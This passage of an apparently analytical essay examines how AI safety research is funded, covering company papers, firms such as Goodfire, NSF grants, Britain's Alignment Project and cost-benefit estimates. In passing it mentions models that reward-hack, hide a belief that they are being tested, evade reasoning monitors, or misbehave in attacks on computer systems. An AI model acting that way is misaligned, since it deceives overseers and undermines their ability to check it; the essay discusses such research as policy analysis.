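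The gap between grants is probably the greater danger for such researchers. UNSW took a limited risk in 2021 because Heiser already had contracts and several likely funders, and could reasonably promise that the team would soon support itself. A university that rescued a theory group with no customers might have to fund it for years.

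## Which safety research companies, customers and investors pay for

Carmakers use seL4 but pay for little of the research behind it. The leading AI companies, by contrast, employ their own safety researchers and publish some of their findings. A public grant adds less when companies already pay for that kind of safety research. Subjects they don't fund, even with billions of dollars to spend, may also have trouble meeting a commercial requirement. AI companies rarely publish budgets for particular kinds of safety research, so most of the evidence about what they fund comes from papers, investments and acquisitions.

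### What AI companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes only technical work on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and puts each paper in the category that fits it best.

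| Research area | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements of their outputs | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 |
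| Honesty | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms | Create simple examples of deception and similar faults to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control | Limit the harm a model can do if its aims differ from its developer's | 0 |

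The first four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and companies have commercial reasons to work on most of those areas. Human feedback makes chatbots more helpful, robustness lets companies sell AI for riskier uses such as driving, and evaluations help satisfy regulators. Research on power-seeking can instead make a product less useful. An AI system that manages a supply chain, for example, has to plan ahead and pursue its goals persistently, and a method for preventing power-seeking could suppress those behaviors.

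Commercial incentives explain interpretability research less well, because customers seldom notice it. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than any general business incentive.

They did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and thought these areas might progress slowly without outside funding. But Halyard's SBIR project, a marketplace of competing AI agents, is multi-agent safety research. DARPA therefore used a programme with a commercial requirement to request research in an area where the three companies had published nothing in those years.

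Paper counts can mislead because companies keep some of their work secret. Delaney and colleagues think secrecy is especially likely for robustness, since publishing a defence can help attackers get around it, while interpretability is fairly harmless to publish. Companies may therefore spend more on robustness than on interpretability despite publishing fewer papers about it. Priorities also change quickly. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 14 outputs from Google DeepMind, including a study of whether models can evade a system that monitors their reasoning. This study is close to control research, which had no papers in the earlier count.

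*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) defined safety more broadly, to include bias and harm from products after release. It compared five companies, the same three plus Meta and Microsoft, with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. It divided credit for papers with authors from several institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities', so companies weren't avoiding the subject.

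Neither companies nor universities wrote much about what happens once people use AI products. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and similar concerns, and found them in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Six company papers dealt with behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

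Within that 4%, the companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which covers false statements and coding errors. The universities published 28, but as a share of all papers, the companies' rate was about twice as high. On misinformation, the companies published eight papers and the universities 53, so the companies' rate was only about a third of the universities'. A customer who gets a wrong answer may cancel a subscription, but the victims of misinformation are often people who never used the product. The pattern is consistent with companies doing less research when they can't capture its benefits, though the numbers are small and a keyword search misses papers that use other words.

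Profit can't explain the whole gap, because the universities neglected these subjects almost as much. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have full records of how people use their products, and that publishing evidence of harm could invite lawsuits. They also say that interest in existential risk has drawn researchers towards alignment and away from harms already happening. If so, some company research doesn't follow commercial incentives, because few customers ask for protection against a distant catastrophe.

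### Security and evaluation firms

Outside the AI companies, security has the clearest market, as economic theory predicts. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, and F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI. The three startups sold tools to protect AI systems from attack, and the buyers already had security customers who might want those tools.

OpenAI was also in early talks to buy the security firm Trail of Bits, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*. Trail of Bits finished second in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge after receiving SBIR money to enter. It was an established business before the contest, so the talks don't show that the award created its value. They are also weak evidence of demand for AI safety. The firm finds and repairs software flaws, and OpenAI wanted to build a cybersecurity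 business, which is a different aim from making its own models more honest.

The market for AI assurance is harder to measure because the term covers so much. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), Britain's technology department estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the country, but only 84 specialised in it. A firm that checks hiring software for bias can sell to thousands of employers, while one that tests whether an advanced model would deceive its overseers has perhaps a dozen possible customers, each of which can do the testing itself.

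Some of those customers want outside help. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. The assessors publish their own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The arrangement is better evidence that AI companies want such assessments than that they would pay the full cost. METR is also a non-profit, so it couldn't lead an SBIR project however much AI companies wanted its work.

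Delaney and colleagues warn that AI companies may prefer evaluators whose tests are easy to pass. Suppose two firms charge the same fee, and one finds serious faults in one model out of ten while the other finds them in four out of ten. The second is more useful to a developer that wants to prevent an accident, but a developer that only wants a certificate will hire the first. A public funder that judges the firms by their sales may therefore reward the less useful one.

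The formula for added value leaves this out, because it gives a project the same value to society whether its funding is private or public. The value of evaluation research depends partly on who pays for it. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropists should support evaluation research regardless of how much AI companies spend on it.

### What Goodfire sells

Investors have put large sums into interpretability, even though it seemed to have no obvious buyer. Goodfire, a San Francisco company, raised $50 million from Anthropic and other investors in April 2025, less than a year after its founding. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The two rounds total $200 million, equal to about 110 typical DARPA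 Phase II awards. By mid-November OpenAI had explored buying the firm, The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a software platform that customers can use to examine a model, change its behaviour and monitor it in operation. They can also use it to extract scientific knowledge that a model has learned from data but that people have not yet noticed.

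As an example of the first use, Goodfire found internal activity linked to a language model's false statements and used it in further training. Goodfire reports that this halved the false statements. As an example of the second, Goodfire worked with the company Prima Mente on a model trained on epigenetic data, which records chemical changes that affect how genes work. The two companies identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by studying what the model had learned.

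The Alzheimer's result could be very valuable, but it isn't AI safety research. Some of Goodfire's valuation therefore reflects hopes for biological discoveries, and a biotechnology company could pay for interpretability without caring whether language models deceive people. The safety research may still benefit, because the same tools serve both purposes.

Safer AI can also bring in revenue directly. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei argues that businesses don't use AI for many high-stakes financial and safety-critical tasks because nobody can fully set limits on what it will do. If interpretability research made it possible to set those limits, AI companies could sell AI for these tasks. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would gain from such sales.

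The product closest to non-commercial safety research may be a monitor for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a signal inside models that accompanies this behaviour. Goodfire built probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to detect the signal in real time. An agent that fakes a passing test isn't doing the job a customer paid for, so the monitor has a commercial use as well as a safety one.

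Private investors were therefore paying for a kind of safety research that DARPA had excluded from its influence topic by banning the use of a model's internal activity.

Investors can still be wrong about the market. A one in five chance that Goodfire becomes a $10 billion company would justify its February valuation, even if it will probably never earn much from customers. A purchase by an AI company would be even weaker evidence of a market, because the buyer might use the technology only on its own models. The buyer could also keep later discoveries secret.

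A sale to OpenAI could also compromise Goodfire's work as an assessor. If Goodfire hopes OpenAI will buy it, it has a reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI, and it would no longer be independent once OpenAI owned it. OpenAI's protocols for assessors cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, but a possible $5 billion sale is an unusually large conflict to manage by disclosure.

### Shorter horizons at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

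As investors became interested in interpretability, two of the leading teams were becoming less ambitious about it. Google DeepMind's team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks by working out how their parts produce their behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress with experiments. The team had earlier published disappointing results from one popular method for breaking a model's activity into understandable parts. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said he was also influenced by Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested.

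Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had mainly worked toward the long-term goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. It now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does some basic science. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better.

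*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate a language model's activations into words. Activations are the long lists of numbers that represent the model's intermediate work. The researchers train two copies of the model. The first learns to turn a list of activations into a written description, and the second learns to recreate the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recreated numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to contain much of the same information.

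The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being truthful or easy to read, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters because a model might behave better during a test than afterwards. Anthropic published the training code and working versions for several open models, which its rivals can use for free. This is some evidence against the prediction that companies pay only for what they can keep to themselves.

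Lindsey gives safety reasons for the new priorities rather than commercial ones. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write is becoming less useful. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems. It already runs monitors based on these tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Anthropic would gain commercially from avoiding another incident, but the change doesn't mean that customers have taken over the research.

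The reason may not matter much to researchers whose ideas take longer to develop. Halyard's two SBIR phases last 36 months, twice the upper end of Anthropic's range, so by this measure a commercial public programme allows more time than the company does. But an employer can keep a team together between projects, while Halyard has to find new funding when the two phases end.

The change affects the value of a public grant in two opposite ways. Suppose the chance that a company would fund a ten-year project to reverse-engineer a model has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2. By the formula for added value, a grant for the project now adds twice as much. But if two expert teams changed course because the approach doesn't work well, the project's expected value should fall too. If it fell by half, the grant would add as much as before. A funder would need to know how much of the change came from the difficulty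 of the research and how much from impatience. Goodfire says it is still investing in foundational interpretability research.

### From alignment research to product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how safety research can become valuable to business. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems to pursue goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to the desired behaviour. One model learned to predict these choices, and the robot's controller learned to behave in ways that the model rated highly.

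The same steps work with text. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method soon became standard for chatbots. But in 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit with no product, so SBIR would have rejected it. A reviewer scoring commercial potential would also have had little reason to foresee ChatGPT.

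Human feedback gives supporters of non-commercial research some reason to hope that work without a buyer today may find one within five years. But it is a famous success, and looking only at successes doesn't show how often such work finds a buyer. Lists of DARPA's successes have the same flaw. A fair test would follow all the alignment ideas of that period, including the ones that never became products.

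Two other methods date from about 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human judge can spot errors more easily. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person works with many copies of an AI system, and a new system learns to imitate the whole team. Both address the main weakness of human feedback, which is that people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues still considered both too undeveloped to help with existing products and expected companies to concentrate on methods that pay off sooner.

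This supports a less encouraging reading, that companies adopt only the safety research that improves their products, though that overstates what they have done so far. Their papers on human feedback also include experiments that had no immediate customer, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one as practice for a time when people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The evidence partly supports both readings. The kinds of safety research that have commercial value change over time, but work that improved chatbots became valuable first, and the harder work still depends on companies being patient. A funder would therefore need to re-estimate every few years, separately for each method, how much funding would come from elsewhere. By 2022, a grant for research on ordinary human feedback would have added little, but a grant for research on debate might still have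 added a lot.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

When a safety method also makes a model more useful, it is hard to tell what the safety research contributed. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models and found that those with higher general capability, or more computing power in training, also scored higher on many safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

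Suppose five models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on general ability, and 25, 42, 58, 83 and 97 on a test of honesty. Because the two sets of scores rise almost together, the maker of a sixth, more capable model could expect a record honesty score without doing any research on honesty, and could then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and argue that safety researchers should aim for safety improvements that don't simply come from greater capability.

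One objection is that if a more capable model gives fewer dangerous answers to medical questions, patients are safer whether or not the improvement came from safety research. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case safety research would explain part of the correlation between capability and safety scores. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good, because a test that measures nothing useful would have one too.

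Their result is still a warning for public funders. If a safety score rises whenever companies build better models, companies will raise it anyway, and a grant to raise it adds little. A commercial requirement makes funders more likely to award such grants, because the projects with the best sales forecasts will often be those that also make models more capable. A funder could guard against this by asking applicants to compare two copies of the same model, one with their method and one without, and report the differences in both safety and capability.

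## What funders without a commercial requirement support

NSF's ordinary research grants, unlike its SBIR awards, don't depend on commercial potential. If commercial requirements are the main reason non-commercial safety research gets little money, these grants should fund a good deal of it.

### NSF's computing grants from 2018 to 2022

The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, estimated in *Trust Issues* how much of NSF's AI money went to "trustworthy AI", the US government's term for systems that are safe, reliable, explainable and fair. NSF had not published a figure, so the federation's analysts searched the awards of NSF's computing directorate for AI terms. The search returned about 1,000 grants a year, many not really about AI. The analysts drew 100 at random from each of five fiscal years, read the titles and abstracts, discarded the grants that weren't about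 AI and sorted the rest by main purpose.

| Research direction | Share of AI money | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% | Training data that teach a vision model reliable patterns |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, about 5–6% in 2022 | An algorithm that learns without using private data |
| Interpretability | About 2% | Finding which features of a CV raise its score with a hiring algorithm |
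| Fairness | About 2% | Removing racial or gender bias from a model |

The four directions together received 10–15% of the money each year, with no clear trend. The share rises to about 18% if projects with trustworthiness as a secondary aim are included. Most of the rest went to making AI more capable or using it in other sciences, such as climatology.

NSF spent about $20 million a year on dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI, or about 2.5% of its nearly $800 million for all AI research. Most of the 10–15% must therefore have come through general competitions, in which researchers chose the subject and won funding on merit.

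NSF's reviewers didn't score proposals on sales prospects, yet its funding favoured roughly the same subjects as the market. Robustness and privacy, which many companies will pay for, ended the period with much larger shares than interpretability, which had hardly any customers at the time. This weakens the case for blaming commercial requirements when funding favours marketable subjects.

The table doesn't list alignment theory or catastrophic risk research because the analysts had no category for them. The analysts would probably have counted such projects as "robustness and safety", along with a lot of engineering, so the projects' share was almost certainly well below 6%.

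The analysts caution that their estimates rest on many judgement calls and on abstracts alone. The small shares are also based on very few grants. If half of the 500 sampled awards were about AI, 2% of those would be five grants, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 5%.

The study also can't show why the safety share was low. Reviewers can fund only what researchers propose, and few academics worked on alignment in 2018. Strauss and colleagues later found a similar share, 12%, among universities' papers, which suggests that NSF's share reflected what academics wanted to study more than reviewers' prejudice. But academics also respond to money, and without a safety programme they have little reason to retrain.

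### NSF since 2025

These figures end before ChatGPT had been available for a full fiscal year, and NSF's priorities have changed since. In 2025 it cancelled more than 1,500 grants, and named diversity and misinformation among the subjects that no longer matched its priorities. Of the four directions, fairness research was the most exposed to these cancellations. The Trump administration also proposed cutting the agency's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for fiscal 2026, while largely sparing AI. Congress rejected the cut and provided about $8.75 billion.

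NSF's two best-known safety programmes had always depended partly on outside funding. Amazon shared the cost of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy helped pay for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which looked for ways to guarantee that a system containing machine learning behaves safely. Neither programme required researchers to develop a product, but both needed a partner whose interests matched the agency's.

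CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. A national commission had recommended $16 billion for that year and $32 billion for the next. If safety research received the same 10–15% share as it did in NSF's old grants, it would have had $330 million to $500 million, but nobody has repeated the federation's count for other agencies or later years.

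### Britain's Alignment Project

Britain's Alignment Project is the clearest example of a government asking for research that no customer has ordered. The AI Security Institute, part of the British technology department, runs the project and opened it for applications in July 2025. Proposals must address one of two questions in the institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt to, or how to design systems that don't attempt them.

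The Alignment Project typically awards grants of £50,000 to £1 million and can also provide computing time, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The UK government's official grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, allows larger sums in some cases and invites applications from fields as different as cognitive science and information theory. A mathematician with a theorem about what training can and can't guarantee would be a natural applicant, but would have had no hope of getting SBIR funding.

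The AI Security Institute reports that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants in February 2026. In one description, the institute gives £27 million as the total available, but in another it says the first round alone awarded more than that. If the first round awarded £27 million, the average grant was about £450,000.

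Hundreds of teams applied when a funder asked for alignment research by name, which suggests that a lack of willing researchers was not the main obstacle at NSF. Some teams had no doubt relabeled their existing work as alignment, which may be why seven out of eight were not shortlisted. But 41 shortlisted proposals also went without a grant, and funding them all at the average grant size would have cost only about £18 million more.

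Halyard's founders started with the question of why agents learn to deceive, which fits the second of the two research questions almost exactly. Under DARPA's SBIR topic, they had to build a marketplace and hope to learn the answer along the way. An average Alignment Project grant has no sales test and would pay them to study the question directly. But at about $1.30 to the pound, its £450,000 would cover less than $100,000 for each of the six researchers for one year, and then Halyard would need another grant.

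The project also has ties to the market, since companies sponsor some alignment theory even if they don't buy it. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft are partners too. These companies can use whatever the researchers publish, so their support looks like Olson's exception to the public-goods problem.

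When the UK government launched the project, it also offered start-ups a route to venture funding from partners. It justified the whole project partly by arguing that solving alignment would remove a barrier to AI adoption and keep Britain competitive. A minister may need that argument to get money from a finance ministry, but applicants don't have to repeat it, and their grants don't depend on whether it is true.

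### Other government and charitable programmes

The institute also runs a smaller scheme for research on what happens when hospitals, power grids and other systems come to rely on AI. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, with larger awards planned. Companies and universities have both published little on AI's effects after release, so the scheme funds work that neither commercial incentives nor academic trends had encouraged.

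ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI. The programme started from the idea that an AI system could propose a plan, such as one for an electricity grid, along with a proof that the plan stays within limits people have set. A much simpler program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI. One branch of the programme worked with likely users in energy, telecoms and clinical trials. ARIA wanted to know what guarantees would be useful to them, but didn't ask them to buy anything.

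ARIA later dropped its plan to spend £18 million on an organisation that would develop specialised AI for the programme, because general-purpose models were improving so fast at mathematics and coding that this no longer seemed the best use of the money. It put more emphasis on the mathematical tools instead. The researchers who had hoped to set up the organisation lost their funding for technical rather than commercial reasons.

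Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, runs the part that funds outside researchers. The institute and its Australian counterpart are partners in the Alignment Project.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited technical proposals in 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40 million. One area was estimating how often a model will misbehave when the behaviour is too rare to appear in tests, which is very valuable work but has no obvious customer. In the same month, Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 safety projects.

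| Programme | Announced sum | What applicants must show instead of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27m | The work addresses risks from misaligned AI |
| Systemic safety grants | About £4m | The work addresses risks from society's use of AI |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59m over several years | The work contributes to the programme's method |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | The work fits the institute's safety priorities |
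| Coefficient Giving's technical call | About $40m | The work falls within 21 listed areas |
| Schmidt Sciences' 2025 grants | $10m | The work advances the science of AI safety |

These sums total around $200 million, about as much as investors put into a single company, Goodfire, in its two most recent funding rounds. The comparison is rough because the Canadian figure includes the institute's own costs, some of the programmes share donors, and the list leaves out smaller charities and earlier grants. But most of this money has to support dozens of teams for several years, so funding for safety research without a buyer is scarce by comparison, even with these funders combined.

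### Relevance in place of revenue

Each of the six programmes has decided which dangers matter and requires proposals to be relevant to them, as at the Foresight Institute. Theorists can meet this requirement more easily than a commercial one, because they only need to argue convincingly that their result would help somebody, even if that person would never pay for it.

Requiring relevance to safety still excludes some work. Suppose a mathematician wants to study how large networks generalise to inputs unlike any they trained on. The result might be essential for predicting when a model will deceive people, or it might be useless for safety. At NSF the proposal could win on scientific merit alone. The Alignment Project would expect an account of how the work reduces the risk from misaligned AI, which nobody may be able to give. Nelson's warning that researchers often can't imagine where basic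 research will lead applies to its relevance to safety as well as its revenue.

American think tanks disagree about how much usefulness the government should demand from research. In 2025 the White House asked for advice on a new national plan for AI research. *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025), from the technology policy institute ITIF, pointed out that other economies were using public research to speed up deployment and become more competitive, and urged the United States to re-examine each part of its strategy in that light. The response from CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, had nearly the opposite emphasis. It noted that American companies had invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, but argued that some kinds of research would stay underfunded if left to commercial incentives alone.

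If the government followed ITIF's advice strictly, a grant with no commercial requirement could come to resemble one that has it. An alignment theorist would have to explain how a proof helps companies deploy AI sooner, which is close to having to name a customer. Linking safety research to deployment has a reasonable basis, because unreliable AI is hard to deploy. New Lines Institute (2026), another think tank, uses this argument to call for $1.5 billion over five years for research on neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. It argues that today's most versatile systems aren't reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. Funders who justify research this way will favour methods that make products dependable over theories of why future systems might resist control.

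### What a large public investment would have to achieve

In March 2026 RAND researchers considered a much larger sum, a $10 billion American investment in making AI trustworthy. They used a break-even analysis, which calculates how well the research would have to work to be worth its cost, so they didn't have to predict how well it will work. According to the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), the analysis covers a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

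The basic calculation is short. If C is the cost of the research and L is the loss from a disaster, the research breaks even when it reduces the probability of the disaster by

C / L

If a long failure of the financial system would cost $1 trillion, a $10 billion programme would have to make it less likely by one percentage point, for example from 5% to 4%, to break even. For a $10 trillion disaster, the required reduction would be a tenth of a point. For a $100 billion disaster it would be ten points, which is hard to believe any research programme could achieve.

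The same calculation can include deaths. American regulators value a life saved at about $10 million, based on the pay people accept for dangerous jobs and what they spend to avoid small risks. At that value, $10 billion is worth spending if it saves 1,000 lives on average. The United States has about 340 million people, so the programme would break even if it cut about 0.0003 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that killed all of them.

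This figure is so small that the result depends almost entirely on whether a person takes such a catastrophe seriously, a disagreement that break-even analysis can quantify but not settle. Someone who thinks the risk is one in ten, and that good research could remove a hundredth of it, would expect benefits worth more than 300 times the programme's cost. Someone who thinks human extinction through AI is a fantasy would see no benefit in trying to prevent it and would count only the benefit of preventing smaller accidents.

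In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses similar reasoning and reaches larger numbers. If avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, and the risk is spread over 20 years, people should be willing to pay about $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP, assuming the spending averts the risk. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even with no value placed on future generations. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion a year, 30 times RAND's programme.

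Neither calculation shows that a government should fund unsaleable research in particular. Part of a $10 billion programme would pay for work that companies would have done anyway. If half the spending went to such work, the other half would have to reduce the risk by twice as much per dollar for the programme to break even. A field that now receives tens of millions a year also can't absorb billions quickly without a sharp fall in quality. The quality of the best 60 proposals out of 800 is weak evidence of the quality of the next 6,000.

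### What specialists would fund

Funders with a larger budget would also need to set priorities. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published a survey in which 53 specialists rated 105 areas of AI reliability and security research on their importance and on how likely more research was to produce useful progress. Areas that scored well included tests for whether models could help people make biological and other weapons, tests for deception and scheming, and the oversight of AI agents.

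NSF favoured other areas between 2018 and 2022, when privacy was growing fastest. Capable AI agents hardly existed then, so a fairer comparison is with the AI companies' published papers up to mid-2024. Only nine of those 80 papers were mainly about safety evaluations.

Many of the research areas that the specialists ranked highly have a possible buyer. Governments want tests for weapons risks, and companies that deploy agents need some way to oversee them. Part of what the specialists most want would therefore meet a commercial requirement, though perhaps in a form that suits one customer. This is partly because the rankings take tractability into account. Work close to current systems scores higher because it gives quick feedback, while a deep theory of alignment could be more important and still rank lower because few people know how to make progress on it.

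Specialists also tend to favor their own subjects, and the 53 who answered can't represent a field that has changed so much since then. A funder could use the ranking to notice neglected areas, but a low score shouldn't disqualify an unusual idea. If every funder followed the same list, the areas at the bottom would depend on luck for funding.

### People, models and computing

A shortage of researchers could limit the field however much money it had, though the evidence on this is limited. More than 3,700 people applied to a fellowship programme that now includes AI safety, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. But the applicants came from many fields and the fellows write policy proposals, so the figure doesn't show that a university could find someone to lead an interpretability laboratory.

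The Alignment Project's 800 applications are better evidence, because most of them were for technical research. They suggest that there are many potential researchers, but that far fewer have a proposal that expert reviewers considered worth a full application. If the shortage is of experienced leaders, doubling the grants next year would mostly raise the pay of existing leaders. Over five years, the same money could train new leaders, provided they trusted the funding to continue.

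Some research also needs access to models that a grant can't easily buy. An outside team can study the internal activity of an open model, but companies decide who may examine their most capable models. OpenAI's embedded assessors have such access, but doctoral students usually don't, and a public grant wouldn't change that unless the funder also negotiated access.

Computing power is also scarce. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing among improving its models, safety research and serving customers. In the model, shifting computing from customers to safety research early on reduces the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the assumed starting risk. Because the starting probabilities are assumptions, these results are not forecasts, but they show how much could depend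 on how companies allocate their computing, which no public funder decides.

A £1 million grant is tiny next to what a leading AI company spends on computing. Experiments on training large models safely may therefore be impossible outside a company, whether or not the funder requires commercial viability. An alignment theorist needs only a salary, colleagues and a modest amount of computing, so money without a commercial requirement should go further for alignment theory than for most other safety research.

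### Political priorities

Public funders without a commercial requirement still answer to politicians. Staff at the American government's AI safety centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department, and the request raised concerns about that independence. If a scientist there wanted to study a danger that embarrassed the administration, pressure from the White House might be a greater obstacle than having to satisfy a paying customer.

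Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and then funded alignment research on a larger scale than before, so a change in political language doesn't always mean a change in the research. NSF, by contrast, cancelled grants that had been won on merit when priorities changed.

Evaluation has a similar problem with companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects that claims about AI safety rely on companies' own tests or on evaluators the companies select. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Evaluators would then not have to please the companies they test, but the body would also need protection from political pressure. Several funders accountable to different people would be safer than one, since researchers whose project offended a ministry could still apply to a charity.

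### Whether charity already fills the gap

If charities will fund any good safety project that lacks a buyer, government money adds little, and it hardly matters whether SBIR turns theorists away. This argument has some merit. Coefficient Giving has supported research that has no commercial market for a decade, and it can move faster than a government. Charities also fund some of the policy research on the subject. RAND acknowledges gifts from or recommended by Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Coefficient Giving for its centre on the geopolitics of advanced AI, and says donors have no influence over its findings.

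Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, argues that philanthropic efforts are limited in funding, scope and breadth, and that the federal government can supply what they can't. It cites the National Institutes of Health, whose investments in biotechnology led to more patents without displacing private investment. That is a useful precedent for company money, but it doesn't show whether government grants would displace charitable ones. A foundation is more likely than a drug company to withdraw when the government funds the same work, because its aim is to fill gaps.

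Charities added money to the government's fund, the Alignment Project. They may have taken it from other safety grants, in which case the field gained less than £27 million. But the joint fund also gave them expert reviewers and access to applicants they might never have found.

Dependence on a few donors is a more serious weakness. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, so two of the donors on RAND's list draw largely on the same fortune. If the couple lost interest in AI safety, many teams with no customers would lose their main sponsor at about the same time. A government can also withdraw support, as NSF's grantees discovered, but the couple and the government are unlikely to do so in the same year.

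The institute could test how well charity fills the gap by asking the 41 teams that reached the Alignment Project's shortlist but didn't win whether a charity or company paid for the same project within a year. Expert reviewers had judged their proposals good enough for a full application, and the work mostly has no buyer. If 35 of the teams had found other funding, the chance of finding it would be about 85%, and each government grant would be adding little. If only five had, the chance would be about 12%.
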